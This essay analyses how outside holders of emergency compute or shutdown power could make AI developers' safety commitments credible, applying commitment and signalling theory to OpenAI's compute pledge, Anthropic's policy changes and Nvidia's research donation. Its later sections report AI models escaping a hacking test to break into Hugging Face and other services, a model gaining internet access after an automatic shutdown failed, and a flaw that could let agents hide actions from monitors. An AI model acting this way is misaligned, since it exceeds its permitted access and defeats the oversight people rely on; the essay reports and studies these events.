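# Emergency compute and shutdown capacity held by outside parties as commitments to AI safety

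## What makes a safety commitment held by an outsider believable

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can back a promise to act safely by giving an outside holder, a party independent of the company, custody of a resource the company values or the power to decide how that resource is used. One form of backing is an emergency compute reserve, which is compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI models) that stays available for safety work or defence in a crisis and that nobody otherwise uses for that purpose. The other is outside shutdown capacity, which is the authority or technical means of someone other than the developer to stop a model or cut off its compute. The condition that releases the reserve or sets off the shutdown is called the trigger.

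As of December 2026, there is no public record of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) placing a dedicated emergency compute reserve with an independent holder, though shutdown capacity exists in partial forms. The case for either therefore relies heavily on theory, most of it from economists and political scientists writing about house sales, job applicants and wars. The developer wants to make what these scholars call a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

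### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a developer announces that it will stop work on any model that fails a certain danger test. The developer benefits at once, because regulators hold back, customers sign contracts, and rivals feel less need to rush. If a model later fails the test, the developer already has those benefits and pausing would be very expensive, so it has a strong incentive to reinterpret the result as ambiguous.

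Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated it with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and says it will not pay for levees. But once houses stand on the plain, building levees is the government's best remaining option. People foresee this, so they build houses there anyway, and the government pays for the levees.

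In their two-period model a policymaker chooses π₁ now and π₂ later, while the public chooses x₁ now and x₂ later, and everyone agrees on the objective *S* to maximise. The public's first choice depends on what it expects π₂ to be. A policymaker who waits until the second period takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0$$

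where X₁ and X₂ are the rules by which the public responds. A policymaker able to fix π₂ in advance would add one more term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]$$

This term is the value of influencing the public's first-period decision through its expectations. By the second period the public has already made that decision, so the term drops out and the policymaker does something different from what would have been best to promise. For an AI developer, x₁ is the trust that others extend today and π₂ is what the developer does when the test comes back bad. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker departs from the plan despite having good aims and weighing the whole future correctly.

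AI companies have mostly kept control over whether they honor their safety promises. Brundage, Avin and colleagues pointed out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that companies' ethics principles were non-binding and that outsiders were poorly placed to check whether companies followed them. Later promises were more specific. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model reaches a stated dangerous capability must have stated protections in place or delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework along these lines, but these were voluntary, and each company enforced its own. OpenAI also kept control of the 20 percent of its compute that it pledged to safety research in 2023.

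Reputation offers some protection, since a developer that breaks its word will be trusted less afterwards. It works less well when the stakes of a single decision are very large. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) notes that the prospect of future dealings may not restrain someone who has a "golden opportunity" to cheat. A model that looks likely to put its owner far ahead of every competitor would be such an opportunity.

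### Hostages

The classic way to make a commitment believable is to give up the freedom to change one's mind. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who wants to pay 16,000 dollars for a house worth 20,000 to him. Simply saying he will pay no more won't convince the seller, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. He would now lose money by paying more, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it.

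The same device supports promises as well as hard bargaining. Schelling observed that corporations have a "right" to be sued. This right lets a corporation borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side knows it has some recourse, though it becomes a burden once someone sues. A developer that accepts an outsider's power to shut it down acquires a similar right.

Raub uses a simple game to show how large the penalty must be. One party decides whether to trust another, who then earns *R* by honouring the trust or a larger amount *T* by abusing it. Without a penalty, the second party would cheat, and the first foresees this and refuses the deal. If the second party can first post a hostage worth *K*, which it loses by cheating, the deal goes through whenever *K* is greater than *T* − *R*, the gain from cheating. For a frontier model, that gain could be an enormous sum.

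Williamson applied the idea of hostages to ordinary commerce in *Credible Commitments* (1983), and set out the model again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the model, a supplier has to pay for specialised equipment, useless for anything else, before the buyer knows what the goods will be worth. As an illustration, suppose that worth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the equipment costs 0.1 and production costs 0.2. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge about 0.355 to break even. If the buyer forfeits a hostage of 0.1 to the supplier on cancelling, the price drops to 0.30 and the buyer's expected gain rises from about 0.208 to 0.22, so the buyer has a selfish reason to offer the hostage. An AI developer might have the same reason, with trust, contracts and lighter regulation as the benefit instead of a lower price.

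Williamson also saw that the holder may cheat. A supplier who profits from keeping the hostage has a motive to provoke the buyer into a breach, or to invoke a technicality. He therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally, and must hand one over to prove his good faith, to send the ugly one, because the pledge should be dear to the giver and of little use to the receiver. But a hostage that is worthless to the holder cannot compensate anyone for a broken promise, and Raub reports that in experiments compensation had a strong effect on trust and cooperation.

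### Costs paid now and costs paid on breaking one's word

A hostage changes what the promiser will want to do later, and observers can also learn something about the promiser from it now. A costly signal is an action that reveals intentions because it is more burdensome for an insincere actor than for a sincere one. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such signals succeed, using the example of employers who can see an applicant's diploma but not their productivity.

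In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone at or above a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants skip the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education doesn't raise anyone's output in the model. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma.

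Governments face the same difficulty when they want rivals to believe them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the two ways to make a signal credible sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it pays up front, whatever happens next. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it fails to follow through, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish it for dropping. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused.

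A developer that buys a hall full of chips and leaves them idle sinks costs, while one that gives an outsider a working off switch ties its hands. The developer loses little by handing over the switch, but a great deal if the trigger ever occurs. The money spent on idle chips is gone whether or not the developer keeps its word next year, so it gives the developer no reason to do so, whereas the switch gives it a continuing reason. Leaders in Fearon's model do better on average by tying their hands, though they run a greater risk of war. A developer that ties its hands runs the corresponding risk of a ruinous shutdown, possibly over a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists rigid and mistaken commitments among the dangers it surveys, and also covers the gains that parties lose when they cannot commit at all.

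A single action can also combine the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005) objected in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that military mobilisation costs money regardless of the outcome but also improves a country's chances if war comes. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. The objection also applies to any safety measure that makes its owner stronger in a crisis, because a developer might want such a measure for reasons unrelated to its promise.

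### A shutdown power as a signal

An outside party's power to shut down a developer could separate careful developers from careless ones. In a hypothetical example, a developer gains 100 from being trusted and loses 1,000 if it is shut down. The chance that the shutdown trigger occurs is 5 percent for a careful developer and 20 percent for a careless one. If the outside party always acts on the trigger, accepting this power means an expected loss of 50 for the careful developer and 200 for the careless one. Only the careful developer accepts, because its expected loss is smaller than the gain from being trusted, so observers can tell the two apart.

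Now let the holder act on the trigger only with probability *q*.

| Probability that the holder acts (*q*) | Expected cost to the careful developer | Expected cost to the careless developer | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 200 | Careful only |
| 60% | 30 | 120 | Careful only |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | Careful; the careless one is indifferent |
| 30% | 15 | 60 | Both |

The careless developer stays out only when 200*q* exceeds 100, so *q* must be greater than one half. The developers decide based on their own estimate of *q*. If they privately think the holder will back down, both sign up, and a public that still takes the signature as proof of care has been misled. This is false reassurance, in which observers become less watchful because of a safeguard that would not work when needed.

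A long record without a trigger does little to show whether the holder would act, because a holder who would act and one who never would look the same until the trigger occurs. If the 5 percent is an annual figure, a careful developer has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one.

The penalty can be too small or too large. If the holder is certain to act, a shutdown costing less than 500 would not keep the careless developer out, and one costing more than 2,000 would drive the careful developer away too. Raub derives the same kind of upper limit for hostages that people can lose through bad luck as well as bad conduct. Even trustworthy people will refuse to post one that is too valuable.

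Williamson's worry about the holder can be added to the same calculation. Suppose the holder always acts on a real trigger, but might also shut the developer down without one. The careful developer's expected cost rises from 50 to 50 plus 950 times the chance of an unjustified shutdown. It passes 100 when that chance is just over 5 percent. A holder who is somewhat too quick to shut developers down therefore loses the careful ones, whose acceptance would have been informative.

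The example assumes that both developers value trust equally and that each knows its own risk. A careless developer would also accept if it believed its risk was 5 percent, or if it stood to gain 250 from being trusted. Even if both assumptions hold, acceptance shows only that a developer expects to avoid the trigger, which is weak evidence of safety if the trigger misses the real danger.

The signal also depends on the developer having had a choice. Spence used "signal" for attributes people can alter, such as education, and "indices" for those they cannot, such as age. A law that lets a government shut down any developer applies to careful and careless developers alike, so submitting to it reveals nothing about intent. (Lobbying for or against the law might, but that is a separate act with its own costs.) The law can still change behaviour. In the example, a developer that cut its risk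 from 20 to 5 percent would save 150 times *q*, so with a reliable holder any precaution costing less than 150 would be worth taking. Such a law can therefore make developers safer without showing which of them would have been safe anyway.

### A reserve rewards the developer that needs it

An emergency compute reserve has the opposite effect, because using it may rescue the developer. If the other numbers stay the same but the trigger releases help worth 1,000 to the developer, instead of causing a shutdown that costs it 1,000, the careful developer expects to gain 50 and the careless one 200. Each also gains 100 from being trusted, so the careful developer would pay up to 150 to set up the reserve and the careless one up to 300. At any price in between, only the careless developer would buy it. This reverses Spence's condition, and an observer who took the reserve as a sign of caution would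 mistake the careless developer for a careful one.

A developer that expects emergency compute may take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, just as people who expect levees build on flood plains. Economists call this moral hazard. The holder could announce that reckless developers will get no help, but that announcement is itself time-inconsistent, because in the middle of a crisis, releasing the compute may be the best option left, whoever caused the crisis.

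Different terms would change the result. If the compute goes to outside defenders and does nothing for the developer's own business, the reserve is a sunk cost. It is then evidence of intent only if a careful developer minds the expense less than a careless one, perhaps because it cares more about the people the reserve would protect. If the developer forfeits the reserve by breaking a stated promise, the reserve is a hostage in Williamson's sense and gives the developer a reason to keep the promise. An announcement that a reserve exists, without its terms, doesn't show which of these cases applies.

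### Five questions about any arrangement

Judging an actual arrangement requires knowing who has custody of the resource, who decides on its use, what triggers that use, how quickly it takes effect, and what the holder gains or loses by acting.

An outsider has custody of compute or a shutdown mechanism only if the developer cannot physically block its use. If the outsider can only ask the developer's engineers to turn a model off, the developer has only made another promise. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff from threats because they cannot open the door whatever anyone says to them.

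A cloud company could own the chips while a regulator or an arbitrator decides when to shut them down. The commitment is then only as firm as whichever party is easier to sway. Schelling warned that a third party can be bought off. In his housing example, a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a set price, but the seller could offer that third party a modest sum to release him. Schelling suggested that spreading the bet over many people would make this harder, but a shutdown that needs many people's approval will also take longer.

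Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement about whether a trigger has been met, because when the moment comes both sides will want to avoid the unpleasant consequence and will look for any excuse. He preferred to attach penalties to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones such as carrying a weapon, rather than to intentions or harms that are hard to prove. His example of failure is from 1950, when the agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies. It had never fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it did. Google DeepMind's framework, as a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer described it, had a similar gap. If a model reached a threshold before protections were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". The primer does endorse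 one device that Schelling would have recognised, setting the trigger at tests easier than the real danger so that it trips while the model is still some way from being dangerous.

Slowness has the same effect as a low *q*. If half of all emergencies are over before the holder can act, even a holder fully determined to act will do so only half the time, and the careless developer in the example no longer has a reason to stay out. But a holder with no time to check will order more unjustified shutdowns.

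The holder's own interest may be the hardest of the five to get right. One set of reading notes on Williamson's 1983 article dismisses the hostage argument on the grounds that the holder will execute the hostage if that is the rational move when the time comes. This is too quick, since Williamson's hostage is money that passes to the injured party, who will gladly take it. The objection has more force against a shutdown, because a supplier that rents out compute loses the rent when it cuts a customer off, and a government may depend on the model it is supposed to stop. A competitor, by contrast, might be too willing to act.

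Schelling suggested using an institution that holds commitments for others for a living and whose success depends on its reputation for never renegotiating, so that no single client can tempt it. But the institution needs occasions to earn that reputation, and a power reserved for catastrophe provides almost none. Schelling addressed this problem with an example from foreign aid. Recipients don't take a threat to cut off all aid seriously because doing so would hurt both sides so badly. They can believe a threat to make a small cut for each small misuse, and after a few such cuts they will expect the next one. Similarly, an outside holder that withdrew a little compute for every late report or missed audit would give developers some evidence of how it would respond to something worse.

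## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and other promises kept in-house

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, which would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

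OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately, because the announcement also advertised jobs, and researchers deciding whether to apply could take the compute as a sign that the company was serious. OpenAI would have to provide the chips later, when it would also want them for its products, so the pledge was exposed to time inconsistency from the start. OpenAI held the chips, decided who used them and judged for itself whether it had kept the pledge.

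### What the team received

Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Six people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra chips for new projects. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

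Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the problems went back to the beginning. If the five are right, the pledge depended on one executive's position in the company.

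In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment, but a later New Yorker investigation was consistent with their account. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of that investigation, the team got about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

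In July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was upholding the commitment and had always meant the compute for safety work throughout the company, not for a single team. Altman then wrote on social media that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

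OpenAI had a point that it hadn't pledged the compute to a single team. In 2023 it promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also said this work would be in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under the 2024 wording, that existing work also counts, so OpenAI could have met much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

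### Twenty percent of what, and by when?

The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, but many people took it to be a share of all the compute OpenAI would ever have. The South China Morning Post reported in a headline that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and the senators asked about "20 percent of its computing resources". Altman's 2024 post also left out "secured to date".

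The gap between the two readings widened quickly. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the company's compute for three years in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, measured by the electrical power it draws. The last two columns below show what a fixed slice of the 2023 amount comes to as the total grows.

| Year | OpenAI's compute (gigawatts) | 20% of the 2023 amount, as a share of the year's total | 5% of the 2023 amount, as a share of the year's total |
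|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Newer chips also do more work for the same power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year once better hardware is counted. At that rate, a 20 percent share would shrink to 1.25 percent in two years if the pledged amount stayed fixed. All of this assumes that "secured" meant chips already running. If OpenAI was also counting chips it had on order, the pledge was larger by an amount no outsider could determine.

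The table has a column for 5 percent because the pledge's period was as unclear as its base. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. On Friar's 2023 figure, a fifth of the fleet running for four years would use 0.16 gigawatt-years, and a twentieth would use 0.04. With the 1.9 gigawatts it had in 2025, OpenAI could have supplied the larger amount in about a month and the smaller in about eight days.

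The third reading favors OpenAI most. If the company could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the 1 to 2 percent that the New Yorker reported did not break the pledge, and nobody could prove a breach before July 2027, three years after OpenAI disbanded the team.

The people who could see the budgets also had reason to keep quiet. OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision and that OpenAI had never used it, and the company told the senators it would not enforce such agreements unless both sides had made the same promise. But the agreements were in force while the team was asking for chips and not getting them, and Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares.

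OpenAI could easily have written a pledge that outsiders could check. It could have promised 40 megawatts of its current chips, running continuously until July 2027, for a published list of projects, and let an auditor read the logs that record which team uses which machines. The auditor could not have forced OpenAI to hand over the chips, but would have exposed any shortfall within a quarter.

### Promises to stop

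OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, has a "stop and assist" clause. If a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and a company about to lose a race is badly placed to judge that. Microsoft, which as an investor had little reason to let OpenAI give its work to a competitor, may also have had a say. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked at OpenAI when Microsoft invested in 2019, and made a clause of this kind his main safety demand. According to notes described by Tech Brew, he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival.

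The clause is still formally in place. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions that included the new corporation adopting the Charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to stopping and assisting, and to describe any preparations it has made.

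Anthropic made a more specific promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it committed to pausing training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it revised the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. This may well be true, but it was just as foreseeable in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer has honestly changed its mind or has found its promise too burdensome. At least Anthropic made the change openly, so nobody has to keep relying on the old promise, whereas OpenAI still describes its 20 percent pledge as intact.

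OpenAI has a similar commitment in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The policy provides for halting development of a model that reaches "critical" capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and California can penalise OpenAI for breaking it. Not For Private Gain points out that the provision for halting development appears only in the older, voluntary document. Its absence from the enforceable one is some evidence that OpenAI does not want this commitment to be firmly binding.

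### A committee with the power to delay releases

Of these arrangements, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to an outside holder. It is a committee of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the corporation, and its members owe a duty only to the mission. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The attorneys general wrote its role into the restructuring terms, so OpenAI cannot quietly drop it.

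The committee has also used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that OpenAI had not pushed back. Schelling thought small interventions like these would make a larger threat believable. They would reassure the public more if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

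Not For Private Gain questions whether the committee is independent or well equipped. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign of staff assigned to help them oversee the corporation. As of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The restructuring terms gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Ten months in, it had instead added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

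In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not named the four. Staff responding to suspicious activity on 27 June had linked it to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents had also crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI had patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models. It also has a right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. That right might cover internal tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract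 that would settle this. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced a different kind of pledge on 18 October 2026. It will put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company that it will wholly own. The fund could finance donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and efforts to deal with AI's effect on jobs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that Anthropic has not yet announced how it will govern the fund.

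Anthropic could use a large block of shares as a hostage, for example by placing them with an independent trustee who would give them away if it broke a stated safety promise. The announcement describes no such arrangement. The fund has a charitable purpose, Anthropic forfeits nothing if it behaves badly, and a company that holds its own shares through a subsidiary has not given them up.

The terms published so far are similarly loose. The fund is to receive another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, which Anthropic has not disclosed. If the value triples from that baseline, the fund would receive 8 percent more shares if each step is half of the baseline (four steps), but only 4 percent if each step is 50 percent on top of the previous one (two steps). The board can also decide to transfer nothing. Anthropic has said that details of the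 thresholds will follow, so it can still clarify how they work.

### Costs that OpenAI has already paid

OpenAI slowed some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run, while smaller-scale training continued. It also slowed down because early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

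OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check models' internal activity as they run and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools, and every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than training it.

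This 20 percent is overhead on monitored inference, so it is not comparable with the 20 percent pledged in 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors. If monitored inference used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the overhead would be 2 percent of the total, about what the 2023 pledge had shrunk to by 2025. OpenAI told reporters that it would not charge customers for the overhead.

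A second, broader pause began on 20 September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluations and any tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, and that OpenAI abandoned the research model's training run and planned a new one. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the incident, an alert went out within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone ended it by hand.

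By pausing, OpenAI sank costs, in Fearon's terms, so the pauses are better evidence of its intent than the 2023 pledge was. How much better depends on whether a careless developer would also have paused. OpenAI had just let its models break into another company, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, so even a developer with no interest in safety would have had good reason to stop and fix its systems.

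Outsiders also had to take much of it on trust. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed complaints from online commenters that they could not verify the security work. Some suspected that a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. According to the same report, investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, while its operating loss widened from 9.3 to 12.3 billion dollars. Those results are a reason to think that the August pause hurt the company, but they would also make an excuse more useful to it.

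Some outside checking has begun. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

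Neither pause obliges OpenAI to pause again. As long as OpenAI keeps paying for the monitoring, the expense is some evidence of its intentions, but the company can cut the monitoring back at any time.

### The developers' case for discretion

Reserving compute for one purpose is expensive. Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly 10 billion dollars for each gigawatt of compute. At that rate, a fifth of its 2023 fleet corresponds to about 400 million dollars in annual revenue, and a fifth of its 2025 fleet to about 4 billion. These figures are based on averages, and the last few chips may earn less, but they suggest how tempting it was to use the pledged compute for other work. OpenAI had put up no collateral to offset that temptation and risked only its reputation.

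Developers can also argue that nobody knows years ahead which safety work will matter. OpenAI said in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially". By May 2024 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted more work on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. The monitoring system of 2026 is arguably a better use of compute than anything OpenAI could have specified three years earlier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related argument when she welcomed the August pause, saying that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, which may be more or less than any period fixed in advance.

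Not For Private Gain replies that the events of August show discretion working badly. The Preparedness Framework said that OpenAI would update it before any model reached a critical level, and would write the safeguards for such models then. OpenAI had not made the update when it classed Astra's hacking abilities as critical, so it had to work out the safeguards under pressure while a large training run was on hold.

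The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave the choice of safety projects open, but it does not explain why the total compute should be uncertain or secret. A developer could move compute freely between safety projects, publish the total chip-hours each quarter, and let an auditor confirm the figure. Flexibility also does not explain why, according to Kahn's sources, OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's requests while the team still existed and had work it wanted to do.

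Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to answer, because a lone pause might do little good. But it is a better argument for a conditional promise than for no promise. A developer could promise to pause if its main rivals also paused, and let someone with no stake in the race determine when they had.

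## Compute held outside the developer, and how an emergency reserve would work

Some compute for safety research is already outside the control of frontier developers. On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would donate computing time worth 250 million dollars over five years to researchers in the United Kingdom, who will study the safety and security of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most of the compute is for the wider British research community, and some will go to Imperial College London and to labs led by Oxford and University College London. At an illustrative price of 2.50 dollars an hour for one GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI work), Nvidia's 50 million dollars a year would keep about 2,300 GPUs running continuously.

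Nvidia will pay British cloud companies for the computing time, so those companies will have custody of the machines and Nvidia will control the money. It has not yet chosen the companies or agreed commercial terms with them, and it did not say in the announcement whether it could end the programme early. It included the usual legal notice that actual results, here including the value, timing and delivery of the compute, may differ from its expectations. Nvidia also promised nothing about its own conduct, so the donation is not a hostage that it would forfeit by breaking a promise. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* points out that Britain has no major AI developer of its own. The researchers will therefore have machines but still depend on foreign companies for access to the most capable models.

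The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that assesses the risks of advanced AI, runs an older programme called the Alignment Project. When it launched in July 2025, the UK government offered grants of up to 1 million pounds and up to 5 million pounds in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. OpenAI added 7.5 million dollars (about 5.6 million pounds) in February 2026. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, this and other new money brought the total to 27 million pounds, and the institute chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

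AWS holds the machines behind those credits, and the UK AI Security Institute selects the projects. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process. That was easy to promise for the first round, because applications had closed the previous September. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the institute allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI could have more say in a later round.

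The UK AI Security Institute can withdraw its support from a project in *The Alignment Project* that falls behind, since it normally pays monthly in arrears and only after the researchers report on agreed milestones. It can also let the whole programme lapse. When it announced the first 60 projects, it said a second round would open in the summer. It now says on the programme's web page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

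OpenAI's grant was a sunk cost equal to less than 2 percent of the annual revenue that corresponded to the compute in its 20 percent pledge. A careless developer could easily afford the same grant, so making one is weak evidence that a developer is careful.

Neither programme is an emergency reserve. When a crisis starts, researchers will already be using the compute, and neither Nvidia nor the institute has announced a way to reassign it. Credits also don't guarantee that any machines will be available. If a shortage doubled the price of a GPU-hour, Nvidia's 50 million dollars would buy half as many hours. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners share computing power with American researchers for everyday projects, is not an emergency reserve either.

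Nvidia could still turn part of its donation into a reserve, because it has not settled the terms. It could require its cloud partners to clear the donated machines within a day whenever a named British authority declared an emergency. Research would stop for a few weeks, and Britain would have about 2,300 GPUs for the emergency at little extra cost.

### An American plan for a computing reserve

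The US government produced the closest design to an emergency compute reserve, intended for hurricanes, epidemics and chemical spills. In March 2020, government agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium to lend supercomputers to researchers studying COVID-19. It had a working process within a week and supported more than 100 projects. But lending the machines delayed their existing users' research and created extra work for the people who ran them.

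The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent version. The council, which coordinates science policy across US agencies, modelled the reserve partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the military call on civilian aircraft in a crisis. Agencies would buy about 20 percent more computing capacity than they normally need and use the extra for ordinary work. In return, the operators would have to hand over a much larger fraction of their machines in an emergency. This arrangement avoids leaving a data centre idle and spares regular users some of the disruption of 2020.

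The plan has progressed slowly. In August 2024, a research institute that advises the White House gathered 20 experts, mostly from government, to discuss how the reserve would respond to a natural gas spill in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) described the reserve as "not yet an operational entity". The experts had not settled which crises it was for, or whether it should support research or the emergency response itself. A pilot office now exists. The latest activity listed by NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, is a workshop in March 2025.

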